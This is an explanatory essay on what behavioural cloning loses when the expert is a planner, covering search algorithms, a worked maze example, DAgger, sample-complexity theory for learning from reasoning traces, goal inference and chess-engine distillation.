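# What behavioural cloning leaves out when the expert plans

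## What does behavioural cloning keep from a planner's demonstrations, and what does it drop?

Behavioural cloning trains a computer program to act using examples that pair a situation with the action an expert took. Supervised learning fits a rule that predicts the action from the situation. Engineers use the method for self-driving cars, robot arms, video games, scheduling software and language models that operate web browsers. The expert may be a person or another program. An expert program often chooses its action by searching a map, looking several moves ahead in a game, or solving an optimisation problem. The examples record the chosen action but omit the computation that produced it.

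A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as a maze drawing that marks a robot and its goal. An *action* is one of the moves available in that state. A *policy* assigns each state an action, or a probability for each available action. The *expert* is the person or system that supplies the demonstrations, and the *learner* is the system that trains on them. A *planner* is an expert that chooses its actions through a computation of many steps, and a *trace* is a record of those steps.

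### The loss and its origin

Write π(a | s) for the probability that the learner's policy gives to action a in state s. Behavioural cloning looks for the policy that makes this average as small as possible:

J(π) = E[ −log π(a | s) ]

The average is over the states the expert visits and the actions it takes there. A learner that gives the expert's action probability 1 has zero loss on that example. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is 1 bit for a probability of one half and about 6.6 bits for a probability of one in a hundred. The formula has no term for how the expert arrived at a, or for what would have happened after some other action.

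*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other machines, still defines behavioural cloning with this formula. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which concerns language models that use websites, writes the same quantity as an average over the tokens, or word fragments, of an expert model's response. Practitioners training such models typically count only the tokens that spell out the action, though one variant also counts the reasoning before it.

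Accounts of behavioural cloning usually begin with ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues place it among the field's earliest successes and credit the name "behavioural cloning" to a 1996 paper by Bain and Sammut. Pomerleau describes the network in *ALVINN* (1989). It took in a coarse camera image and a laser range image, totalling 1,217 numbers, and passed them through 29 hidden units to 45 steering units. It trained on 1,200 simulated pictures of roads. The correct answer for each picture was the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. After 40 passes through the data, the network came within two steering units of the correct answer about 90% of the time on new simulated pictures, and it drove the van at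 half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wood.

The answers used in that training came from the geometry of the simulated roads, not from a human driver. Even this first expert therefore had information that the network could only estimate from pixels: the position of the road's centre. Training on human driving came soon after. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) reports that the network could learn to drive in under five minutes from a human driver's demonstrations.

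The field has stayed with bare pairs partly because they are convenient. People can often demonstrate a task that they could not program, and once the demonstrations take the form of inputs and correct outputs, every tool of supervised learning applies to them. When the expert is a planner, the copy is also faster. Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, review systems that imitate optimisation software on problems such as vehicle dispatch, where the copy answers in milliseconds and the original needs seconds or minutes. Pairs also have the same format whether a person, a route finder or a game engine produced them. Planning algorithms, by contrast, differ from one application to the next, and their intermediate steps share no standard representation, as Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Chain of Thought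 Imitation with Procedure Cloning*.

### How three planners choose an action

Breadth-first search explores a map in order of distance from the start. It keeps a queue of cells to examine, which at first holds only the starting cell. It repeatedly takes the cell at the front of the queue, looks at each neighbour it has not yet seen, records which cell it reached that neighbour from, and puts the neighbour at the back. Because the queue is first in, first out, the search reaches every cell one move away before any cell two moves away, and so on. The cells in the queue form the *frontier*. When the search reaches the goal, it follows these records back to the start to recover the path, and the first move of that path is the action. A program could log the order of the cells, the frontier at each moment, the link from each cell to the one before it, and the walk back.

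A* adds a guess about the distance still to go. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, score each place n as

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest route from the start to n found so far and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost. For road travel, h might be the straight-line distance to the destination. The algorithm marks the start "open". It then repeatedly picks the open place with the smallest f, marks it "closed", scores its neighbours and opens them. If it finds a cheaper way to a closed place, it opens that place again. It stops when the place it picks is the goal itself, then chains back through its stored pointers. If h never exceeds the true remaining cost, the path that A* returns is a cheapest one. Its log could hold every score, every opening and closing, and every change of mind.

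Monte Carlo tree search suits games, where the tree of possible futures is too large to exhaust. It needs a simulator, a program that computes what happens after a given action. Each run starts from the current position and follows promising actions down the part of the tree built so far. At the bottom it adds a new position, estimates how play would go on from there, and passes the result back up to every position along the route. In the version that Yang and colleagues ran on miniature Atari games, the search follows the action with the highest value of

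Q(s, a) + β · π_prior(a | s) · √N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1)

Here Q(s, a) is the current estimate of how well action a turns out, N(s) counts visits to the position, and N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried a there. The term π_prior is a first guess at which actions are good, and β sets the weight of everything after the plus sign. Rarely tried actions get a bonus that shrinks as the search tries them more. After 500 such runs, the planner acts on the values it has gathered. A full log would contain the whole tree, with its counts, values and simulated continuations. That is bulky and awkward to write as a sequence, so anyone who records a trace of this search has to decide which part to keep.

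### A maze worked by hand

In the maze below, letters name the rows, numbers name the columns, and # marks a wall. A robot starts at S and has to reach G.

```
     1   2   3   4
A    .   .   .   .
B    .   #   #   G
C    S   .   .   #
D    #   #   .   .
```

The goal lies one row up and three columns to the right, so a step to the right looks sensible. The corridor on that side even comes to C3, which touches the goal's cell at a corner. Breadth-first search from C1 spreads out like this:

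| Moves from start | Cells the search reaches |
|---|---|
| 0 | C1 |
| 1 | B1, C2 |
| 2 | A1, C3 |
| 3 | A2, D3 |
| 4 | A3, D4 |
| 5 | A4 |
| 6 | B4, the goal |

For four rounds, the search advances along both corridors at the same rate. In the fifth, the right-hand branch ends because D4 has no unseen neighbour. The upper branch reaches the goal one round later, and the search follows its links back from B4 through A4, A3, A2, A1 and B1 to C1. The step from C1 to B1 is upward, so the planner's action is *up*.

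Behavioural cloning stores this demonstration as a pair:

```
state:   the maze, robot at C1
action:  up
```

A dataset that keeps the trace stores a triple:

```
state:   the maze, robot at C1
trace:   C1 | B1 C2 | A1 C3 | A2 D3 | A3 D4 | A4 | B4
         back: B4 A4 A3 A2 A1 B1 C1
action:  up
```

With four possible moves, the label in the pair carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and less when the learner can already guess the move. The walk to the goal has six labels (up, up, right, right, right, down), which carry at most 12 bits in total. The trace from the first state alone lists all eleven open cells, the order in which the search reached them, and which of them lay on the way to the goal.

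Many procedures fit those six labels, including A*. If h counts the rows and columns between a cell and the goal and ignores walls, then B1, C2 and C3 all score 4 while A1 scores 6. A* therefore explores the right-hand corridor as far as C3 before it examines A1 and commits to the upper route. It produces the same pairs as breadth-first search despite having a different trace. A much cruder rule also fits: go up if the way is open, otherwise right, otherwise down. That rule involves no search and would send the robot the wrong way in most other mazes, but its cloning loss on these six examples is zero.

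### What the pair omits

A pair leaves out three kinds of thing, and the remedy for one does little for the others.

One thing behavioural cloning drops is how good or bad the expert's rejected actions were. Suppose that a blocked move wastes a turn. From C1 the robot then needs 6 moves if it starts by going up, 7 if it first bumps into the wall on its left or below, and 8 if it first steps right. The label *up* marks all three alternatives as equally wrong. That hardly matters in this maze, but *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives an example where it matters a great deal. A car learns to drive along the edge of a cliff, and a method that scores only agreement with the expert counts a slight wobble and a plunge over the edge as one mistake each. The paper's algorithm, AggreVaTe, also records the consequences of actions. It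 interrupts a drive at a random moment, tries some action, hands control back to the expert, and records the total penalty for the rest of the trip. The learner then trains to pick actions with a low recorded penalty.

Ross and Bagnell also describe a weakness of such costs, which is that they measure how well the *expert* would do afterwards. If the expert can drive a narrow road between two cliffs and the learner cannot, the recorded cost is still lower for the narrow road than for a longer, safer one that the learner could have driven.

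The pair also omits the steps that led to the choice, which in the maze are the spreading frontier and the walk back. These steps contain different information from the costs. A learner told that *right* costs 8 moves can avoid it here, but it has no record of the corridor that ended at D4, and so no example of how to find a dead end in a new maze. The breadth-first trace, in turn, never contains the number 8, because the search stops at the goal without working out the best route for a robot that has stepped right. Yang and colleagues proposed *procedure cloning*, which trains the learner to generate the steps before it gives the action, to restore this missing information.

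Lastly, behavioural cloning leaves out the tools and facts that the expert used. Nothing of this kind is lost in the maze, because the learner sees the same map as the planner. If the robot could see only the four cells around it, then at C1 it would see openings above and to the right but could not tell which corridor is the dead end. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an example from the video game *Super Mario Bros.* The expert was a near-optimal planner that could read the game's internal state and simulate exactly what each future action would do. The learner had no access to the internal state or the simulator, and its input described a grid of 22 by 22 cells around Mario over the last four images, together with his recent actions and condition.

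A simulator computes consequences, and a learner that sees the full state might in principle learn to compute them too, though this would take extra computation. But the learner can't compute facts that are hidden from it. Gawas and colleagues describe "full-information" experts for scheduling problems, which solve each instance using the demands and arrivals that actually occurred later. A learner can't work out from today's schedule who will fall ill tomorrow. The *imitation gap* is the shortfall that results when a learner copies an expert that has more observations.

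### Compounding error is a different problem

Most discussions of what goes wrong in behavioural cloning concern a different problem, in which the learner drifts into states the expert never visited. Pomerleau warned in 1989 that a network must be trained on examples of returning to the centre of the road after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving. In the maze, for example, the rule "up, otherwise right, otherwise down" copies the planner perfectly from C1 to the goal. But if the robot is pushed one cell to the right, to C2, the rule takes it to C3, down to D3, back up to C3, and so on for ever. The six demonstrations never passed through C2, so the rule was not penalised for what it does there.

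Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned this into a bound. If a cloned policy errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, its extra loss over a task of T steps can grow as fast as T²ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the argument. The chance that the first error falls at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and a learner that never recovers loses the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Summed over all t, the expected loss is at most εT(T + 1)/2. With an error rate of 1% and a task of 100 steps, such a learner loses about 37 steps on average, whereas one that recovered at once from each error would make one mistake on average.

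DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is the standard remedy. Ross and colleagues start with an ordinary cloned policy, let it act, and ask the expert what it would have done in each state the learner reached. They add these new pairs to the old ones, train again, and repeat. In a kart-racing game with a human expert, plain cloning did not improve with more data, because most laps looked alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the policy no longer fell off the track. In the Mario experiment, the cloned player often stood pressed against an obstacle. The planner always jumped from well before an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed how to get out of that position. DAgger added examples that did, and the best version travelled about 3,030 units on stages roughly 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

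The method is still in use, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) applies a variant of it to test how much of a robot's trouble comes from drift. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that the T² factor is avoidable. When a deterministic expert and the learner each use one policy for all time steps, cloning with the logarithmic loss above needs an amount of data that grows only linearly with the length of the task, and querying the expert does not generally improve on this without further assumptions. The T² factor remains when the learner has to fit a separate policy for each time step, so T²ε describes a worst case. The kart and Mario results show that drift can still ruin a policy in practice, and Foster and colleagues expect interaction with the expert to help in real applications, for reasons that the usual assumptions are too coarse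 to capture.

Drift and omission can each occur without the other. A network that copies a person steering by reflex can still wander off the road, even though that person ran no search worth recording. Conversely, a learner placed in an unfamiliar maze can choose wrongly on its first move, before any drift, because it never learned how to find paths. The two problems also interact. In a simulated task of assigning patients to physicians, Gawas and colleagues found that DAgger brought real gains mainly when the expert had known the future. Learners that copied planners without foresight already did well from a single batch of demonstrations. This single case study suggests that some of what looks like drift may start with a demonstration that the learner could not make sense of.

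DAgger changes which states the learner has labels for, but each label is still only an action. If the robot in the maze strays to C2, the planner runs a new search from there, finds the seven-move route back past C1, and adds the pair (C2, *left*) to the data. As before, the pair leaves out the frontier and the walk back. It also leaves out the costs, which matter in Ross and Bagnell's cliff example. Once a car has gone over the edge, the expert simply holds the wheel straight, which is easy to imitate, so a method that rewards only agreement with the expert may favour a policy that drives off the edge. In the Mario experiment, the planner labelled 5,000 states in each of 20 rounds, about 100,000 in all, and could simulate the consequences of every action it considered, but each label gave the learner only the setting of four buttons.

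## If the state determines the expert's action, why do the dropped steps matter?

There is a good argument that the dropped steps should not matter. Breadth-first search that always examines neighbours in the same order is deterministic, so it returns the same action every time for a given maze and starting cell. If the learner sees the same maze, the planner is a function from states to actions. The trace is also a function of the state, since anyone who has the maze and the algorithm can regenerate it. The trace therefore contains no fact about the world that the state lacks, and unlimited state-action pairs would determine the right action in every state the data cover.

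This argument fails for experts that used hidden facts, but it is correct for a planner that sees what the learner sees. In that case, it narrows down where the loss could come from. The learner might need far more pairs than it would need traces. It might have enough pairs but no feasible way to compute the function from them. Or it might meet states outside the data, where functions that fit all the pairs give different actions.

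### One rule, applied many times

Most of the theory uses a model from *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025). A *generator* f reads a string of symbols and produces the next symbol. Starting with an input x, we apply f to the current string and append the result, repeating this for T rounds. The last symbol is the answer, and the generated symbols before it are intermediate steps. Every round uses the same f, just as a search loop runs the same code on every pass.

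The breadth-first trace from the maze fits this format. It has eleven cells for the search, seven for the walk back and one action, so T = 19. Here f is the rule that computes the next entry from the maze and the log so far.

Under *end-to-end supervision*, the learner trains on inputs and final symbols. Under *trace supervision*, it trains on inputs and all T symbols. At test time, the learner in both settings must predict the final symbol for a new input, and mistakes in the intermediate steps don't count. Both settings assume that the expert's f belongs to a known class of candidate rules. The *sample complexity* is the number of examples that guarantees an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for any distribution of inputs.

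A trace of T symbols gives T labelled examples of f. In the maze, the correct output is C1 for the maze alone, B1 for the maze followed by C1, and so on, so one demonstration gives 19 examples. A learner with only the pair sees the maze and the word *up*, and has to find a rule that connects them through 18 unknown steps.

### How the number of examples grows with the computation

The *VC dimension* measures how flexible a class of yes-or-no rules is. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes if the number is at least c" have VC dimension 1 because they can label any single number either way, but no such rule labels 3 yes and 5 no. In ordinary supervised learning, a class with VC dimension d has a sample complexity proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε.

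For generators that write bits, Joshi and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed grows no faster than d·T with pairs and d·log T with traces. A class with VC dimension d can label N points in at most (eN/d)^d ways, and the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of N. With m traces, the learner knows every string to which the expert applied f, so N = mT, and its logarithm contributes log T. With m pairs, each input might have grown into any of about 2^T strings, so N can be as large as m·2^T, and its logarithm contributes T.

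For some classes, the growth with T under end-to-end supervision is unavoidable. For every d and T, Joshi and colleagues constructed a class on which any learner with fewer than dT/2 pairs has error at least 1/4 with probability 0.8 for some target rule. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran showed in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (April 2026) that with traces the sample complexity has a bound independent of T for every class of finite VC dimension, so the log T for traces was an artefact of the proof method. They also showed that with pairs, essentially any rate of growth between constant and linear, including log T and √T, occurs in some class.

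One of their examples shows the difference. Each rule in the class has its own infinite string of bits. If the input is a beginning of that string, the rule outputs the string's next bit, and otherwise it outputs 0. The VC dimension of this class is 1. Suppose the expert's string begins with T zeros and each input is a run of 1 to T zeros. For an input of j zeros, the answer after T steps is bit j + T of the string. A pair supplies only that bit, which doesn't help with any other input. The trace from the same input contains bits j + 1 to j + T, which include the answers for every shorter input.

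If all inputs are equally likely and the remaining bits are random, a learner that guesses whatever it has not seen needs about 9 traces to reduce its average error to 5%, however large T is. With pairs, it needs about 2.3T examples, or 2,300 when T is 1,000.

The bound of Hanneke and colleagues had a multiplier that could be exponentially larger than d. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) removed that multiplier in July. It shows that learning to reproduce an entire trace without a wrong symbol takes no more examples, up to a constant factor, than learning a single step in the worst case. But for each new test input, Li's learner has to build a graph of all the traces that the class could generate on that input and the training inputs, so nobody could run it on a problem of realistic size.

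*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) reached the same rate for binary symbols with a much simpler method. The method fits a rule to each of roughly log(T/δ) random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote at every step. A single fitted rule can need log T times more data, as Li proved, because it has to be right at all T steps. The vote only needs most of the rules to be right at each step, so different rules can fail at different steps.

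All these are worst-case results over classes that can be designed freely. A more natural class is *linear thresholds*, where f outputs 1 when a weighted sum of the last d bits reaches a threshold. For these, Joshi and colleagues had upper bounds of order d² for pairs and d·log T for traces, but did not know whether the gap was real. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel settled the question in *On the VC Dimension of Autoregressive Linear Threshold Functions* (October 2026). When T is at least d², learning from pairs takes on the order of d² examples, whereas learning from traces takes on the order of d.

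The proof encodes about d² arbitrary labels in the d weights by treating each row of labels as the binary digits of one number. The rule then recovers the digits one per round. If the number is 21 and the rule has recovered 16, it checks whether 21 − 16 is at least 4 and writes a 1 for that digit. However, the proved lower bound on the VC dimension is d²/3024², which is larger than d only when d exceeds nine million. The theorem therefore establishes how the gap grows but gives no useful estimate of its size for, say, d = 1,000.

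### What one trace is worth

Bounds of this kind measure how complicated the class is. They do not measure how informative the traces are, and for a finite class of candidate rules the basic theorem of Joshi and colleagues gives the same number of examples with traces as without them. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, supplied the missing quantity, where CoT stands for "chain of thought". A hypothesis here produces both a trace and an answer for each input. For two hypotheses, they define

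I(h₁, h₂) = −ln P[h₁ and h₂ give the same trace and the same answer]

where the probability is over random inputs. The *CoT information* at error level ε, written I(ε), is the smallest value of I(h\*, h), where h\* is the true hypothesis and h ranges over all hypotheses whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. It measures how quickly the data expose the bad hypothesis that is hardest to detect.

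The sample complexity follows in three lines. A bad hypothesis agrees with one random example with probability at most e^(−I(ε)), so it survives m examples with probability at most e^(−m·I(ε)). With |H| hypotheses in the class, the chance that any bad one survives is at most |H|·e^(−m·I(ε)). Setting this equal to δ gives

m = (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / I(ε)

With pairs alone, the same argument gives a bound with ε in the denominator instead of I(ε). Infinite classes have a similar bound, with a VC dimension instead of ln |H| and some extra logarithms. Traces therefore change the number of examples required from roughly d/ε to roughly d/I(ε), where d measures the size of the class. Since I(ε) is never smaller than ε, traces cannot increase this number if the true hypothesis is in the class.

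For a class of a million hypotheses, ln |H| is about 13.8. With a target error of 1%, and leaving out the confidence term, learning from pairs requires 13.8/0.01, or roughly 1,400 examples. If every hypothesis that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs produces a different trace on at least half of all inputs, then I(ε) is at least ln 2, about 0.69, and 20 examples with traces are enough. Requiring 95% confidence adds 3 to both numerators and raises the counts to about 1,700 and 25.

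A hypothesis with few wrong answers could plausibly have many wrong traces. For example, a search rule might mishandle one shape of dead end. It would pick a wrong first move only when such a dead end affects the choice of route, but its log would contain an error whenever the search reached one anywhere in the maze.

Altabaa and colleagues tested the formula on finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time, move between a few internal states, and accept or reject the string at the end. The trace was the sequence of states. For strings of ten symbols, the formula predicted that one trace would be as informative as about 600 pairs. In simulations with 500 repetitions, traces reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of between 100 and 1,000. Traces were more informative for longer strings because each string passed through more of the machine. Showing the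 learner only the first few states of each trace gave most of the benefit.

For linear thresholds with d = 8 and T = 16, the predicted saving was sixfold and the measured saving was about fivefold. These classes were small enough for the experimenters to list every hypothesis and pick at random from those that fitted the data. The results are good evidence for the formula, but a neural network trained by gradient descent does not learn this way, so a 600-fold saving there would need separate evidence.

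A trace can also be useless to the learner. Suppose the planner's log contains only the map as the program loaded it, cell by cell. Every hypothesis then produces the same log. A hypothesis that is wrong on 1% of inputs still matches the expert's log and action on the other 99%, so I(ε) is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, and the learner again needs about 1,400 examples. More generally, Altabaa and colleagues show that traces don't reduce the number of examples needed when the class lets any way of producing traces be combined with any way of producing answers. At the other extreme, if the log contains the planner's whole program, one example is enough.

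Traces can even do harm when no hypothesis in the class can produce them. Altabaa and colleagues describe a class in which one hypothesis gives perfect answers but none ever reproduces an expert trace. A learner that tries to match the traces has no basis for choosing, because every hypothesis is equally bad at it. A learner that ignored the traces would find the perfect hypothesis from an ordinary number of pairs. A network too small to carry out the arithmetic in an A\* log could have this problem.

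Logs that mix traces from different planners are another hazard. In the maze, breadth-first search and A\* took the same actions but left different traces. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) studies such data, where several generators agree on every answer but differ in their steps. According to Doron-Arad and colleagues, that paper shows that traces from even a few generators can make learning computationally hard.

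### A ceiling on the saving

The ratio between the two requirements cannot grow without limit, at least if the learner with traces has to be somewhat more accurate. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, first posted in August 2026, proved this for generators that draw each bit at random, much as a language model samples its next word. The learner estimates the probability that the last bit is 1. Its error is the average extra logarithmic loss from using the estimate in place of the true probability. For every class, every number of steps M, and ε up to 1, at a confidence of two thirds,

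m_pairs(ε) ≤ (40M/ε) · (1 + m_traces(ε/24))

Some classes do have a gap of order M/ε, so no better general bound of this form is possible except in the constants.

The proof uses brute force to turn any method for learning from traces into one for learning from pairs. If the method needs n traces, we take n inputs whose traces are unknown, list all 2^(nM) ways of filling in the nM missing bits, and run the method on each. One of these ways matches the true traces, so with good probability at least one of the resulting predictors is accurate. We then use fresh pairs to combine the candidates into a single accurate predictor. This takes about (ln K)/ε examples for K candidates, and since ln K is proportional to nM, the total is about nM/ε.

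As a statement about data, this supports the objection at the start of the section, because a bounded number of pairs can always substitute for traces. But it is infeasible as a method, since 20 traces of 19 bits each can be filled in 2^380 ways, which is more than 10^114. The theorem limits the number of examples but not the running time.

The ceiling also disappears if both learners have to reach exactly the same accuracy. Doron-Arad and colleagues constructed classes in which traces reveal one bit that lets the learner guess even odds almost everywhere and still have an error of at most ε. A learner with pairs hardly ever sees the input that would give it this bit, so it has to learn an arbitrarily long list of other probabilities instead. The construction depends on ε, and Doron-Arad and colleagues warn against expecting such gaps in natural classes.

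### Enough data, but no way to use it

A planner is usually a short program that runs for a long time, and for short programs the objection is nearly right about the number of examples needed. Joshi and colleagues observe that there are only about 2^S programs of S bits, so the number of pairs needed depends on the program's length and not on its running time. By the formula for finite classes, a 1,000-bit planner requires about 70,000 pairs for an error of 1%, before the confidence term. But the learner still has to find a program that fits those pairs, and it cannot try 2^1000 candidates.

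Traces remove this obstacle whenever single steps are easy to learn. The learner breaks m traces into mT labelled examples of f and solves one ordinary supervised problem. For linear thresholds, that problem is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time, so the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Joshi and colleagues also built a class of generators that can simulate any small program written as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. With traces, the training time is polynomial in the program's running time, and the number of examples depends mainly on the program's size.

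No algorithm can learn iterated linear thresholds in polynomial time without traces, assuming that certain circuits are hard to learn. These circuits have a fixed number of layers of threshold gates, and learning them is hard if, for example, the RSA encryption function is hard to invert. The proof shows that a single threshold rule, applied repeatedly, can reproduce any such circuit, so a fast method for learning the rule from pairs of inputs and final outputs would also learn the circuits. The result holds even for learners whose output is not itself a threshold rule.

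Doron-Arad and colleagues have a similar result for logistic rules, in which the weighted sum sets the probability of writing a 1. Their proof relies on the apparent difficulty of a problem called *learning parity with noise*. The learner sees random strings of bits and is told, for each one, whether the number of 1s in the same secret subset of positions is odd or even. A fixed fraction of these answers are wrong. No fast method of finding the subset is known.

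In the construction, the generator's early steps count the 1s in the secret positions. Step k almost always outputs 1 if at least k of those positions hold a 1, and 0 otherwise. The last step converts the count into odd or even and adds the noise. Someone who sees the count for many strings can work out the secret positions with simple statistics, but if they see only the last bit for each string, they have to solve the puzzle.

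| | From pairs | From traces |
|---|---|---|
| Linear thresholds, T ≥ d²: examples | order d² | order d |
| Linear thresholds: polynomial-time learning | impossible if threshold circuits are hard to learn | possible |
| Logistic rules, T = d²: examples, ignoring logarithms | order d² | order d |
| Logistic rules: polynomial-time learning | impossible if noisy parity is hard | possible |

For logistic rules with unrestricted weights, nobody yet knows whether one method can run fast and also need as few traces as the table suggests.

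The best answer to the objection is that the pairs do determine the function, but nobody can extract it from them. However, the theorems show only that no fast method works for every rule in the class, so breadth-first search on ordinary mazes, or a chess engine's choice of moves, may not be among the hard cases. Whether a network can learn a particular planner from the planner's choices has to be tested, and also depends on how much computation fits into one pass through the network.

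### States outside the data

All the guarantees so far assume that the test inputs come from the same source as the training inputs. If the training data contained only mazes and positions where the crude maze rule, "up, otherwise right, otherwise down", agrees with the planner, no number of training pairs would distinguish the rule from the planner. The rule would still fail in other mazes.

A trace can rule out the crude rule at once, because the breadth-first log lists D3 and D4, the far end of the blind corridor, and a program that follows only that rule from C1 never goes there. Altabaa and colleagues define a version of CoT information for when the training and test inputs have different distributions, and they give a sample bound and simulations for it.

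This argument holds only if the action depends on the steps. A network might learn to write a perfect log and still choose its move by the crude rule, so that the log would not improve the choice. The theory rules this out only through its choice of model class, so finding out what a real network does requires experiments, such as training on traces swapped between problems.

### Which goal, and which planner?

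Suppose now that the learner has the right action for every state of every possible maze. It still may not know what the expert was trying to achieve. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made this point in a 2018 paper, *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They use the word "planner" more broadly, for any mapping p that turns a goal R into a policy π, whether it does so well or badly:

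p(R) = π

An observer sees only π and would like to recover both p and R, but many combinations fit. The robot in the maze may want to reach G and plan well. It may want to stay away from G but always choose the worst action for that goal. Or it may want nothing and make certain moves in each maze out of habit. The robot would behave identically in every situation in all three cases, so further observation can't tell them apart.

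Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest computer program, is not enough to favour the first description. Adding a few lines to a program for π produces a trivial explanation, either a planner that ignores its goal and outputs π or a perfect planner whose goal is to do exactly what π does. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to compute π, so the trivial ones are at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann add that the true explanation of a human being is probably longer, since it also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. They conclude that an observer has to bring in assumptions about what people want or how they err, which behaviour alone cannot supply.

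Daniel Kokotajlo objected in 2019 that a parallel argument would show that physicists cannot separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions of the universe, though they seem to do so. The disagreement depends on whether the true goal and planner might be the shortest way to specify the behaviour. "Within a fixed number of bits" does not rule that out. It seems quite likely for a program such as breadth-first search, but much less clear for humans, who have many inconsistent habits.

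Another response is to accept the result and look for modest assumptions that would be enough. Rohin Shah and colleagues, also in 2019, tried to learn a person's systematic errors from data, either by including some tasks where the goal was already known or by assuming that the person was close to rational.

The ambiguity matters when a learner is supposed to do better than the expert, correct the expert's mistakes, or pursue the same goal with a different body or different tools, because the learner then has to distinguish intended behaviour from errors. The ambiguity is harmless when the learner only has to copy the expert, since every explanation predicts the same actions.

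A trace helps with part of this problem. A log of states that spread outward from the start, stop at G, and then lead back to the start is strong evidence that the robot searched for G. It rules out a robot that moves by habit without searching, but not one that also writes such logs by habit. Armstrong and Mindermann's construction works just as well if "behaviour" includes the log, because a trivial planner can output the log along with the action.

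Recording the steps doesn't rule out the reversed goal either. An A\* log shows that the algorithm always picks the place with the smallest f. The planner is sensible if f is a cost and perverse if f is something it values, but the log is the same in both cases. The two explanations agree on every trace and answer, so the information that separates them, as Altabaa and colleagues define it, is −ln 1 = 0. To choose between them, an observer needs to know what the numbers stand for. The programmer of a route finder can look this up, but an observer of a human expert usually cannot.

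## How far can a network get by copying only a planner's choices?

The best evidence that a network can learn a planner from its answers alone comes from chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, to score every legal move in positions from 10 million human games on Lichess. Stockfish searches possible continuations before it scores a move. It spent 50 milliseconds on each move to estimate the player's chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves from about 530 million positions, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 24 years.

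Ruoss and colleagues then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the scores. The largest had 270 million parameters in 16 layers. It took a position, written in 77 characters, plus one legal move, and gave a probability for each of 128 ranges of winning chance. To play, a program runs the network on every legal move and picks the move with the highest expected score. The training data contained none of the continuations that Stockfish had examined.

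In blitz, a fast form of chess, the largest network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 against human opponents, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each of which counted as solved only if every move was correct. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so memorised answers can't explain the result.

### How close the copy came to the original

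The 2895 rating rests on 174 games. Against other programs on Lichess, the same network was rated only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. The two ratings may not be comparable, people resign lost positions while programs play on, and programs punish the network's occasional blunders more severely. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer the word "master" for networks of this kind, partly because nobody has tested them at slow time controls.

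The network also had some help from Stockfish during play. Ruoss and colleagues had labelled every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, so the labels did not distinguish a mate in three moves from a mate in five. In one game, a smaller version of the network chose a slower mate over a quicker one. A planner that has found a mate in five can play it out, but the network starts afresh on every move and may keep switching between winning plans until the game ends in a draw. When the network scored its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish rated highest. This help came only in positions that were already won, but it supplied the rest of the plan, which the training data had left out.

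Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament among programs, whose ratings are on a different scale from Lichess ratings against people:

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per move (the expert) | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela Chess Zero, move-proposing network only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, with 400 search simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |

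The transformer is rated 412 Elo points below the expert it copied, so it should score about 8.5 points in 100 games against it, counting a draw as half a point. Adding parameters brought diminishing returns. Going from 9 million to 136 million added 234 Elo points, and then doubling the size added 40. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that perfect *distillation* (training one system to reproduce another's outputs) remains out of reach, and they do not know whether larger networks would close the gap.

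Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, gives a cleaner measure of what search adds, because the same network plays with and without it. The network learns to propose moves by imitating the engine's own Monte Carlo tree search. Running that search during play still raises the rating by 566 points, even though the network has already trained on the search's results.

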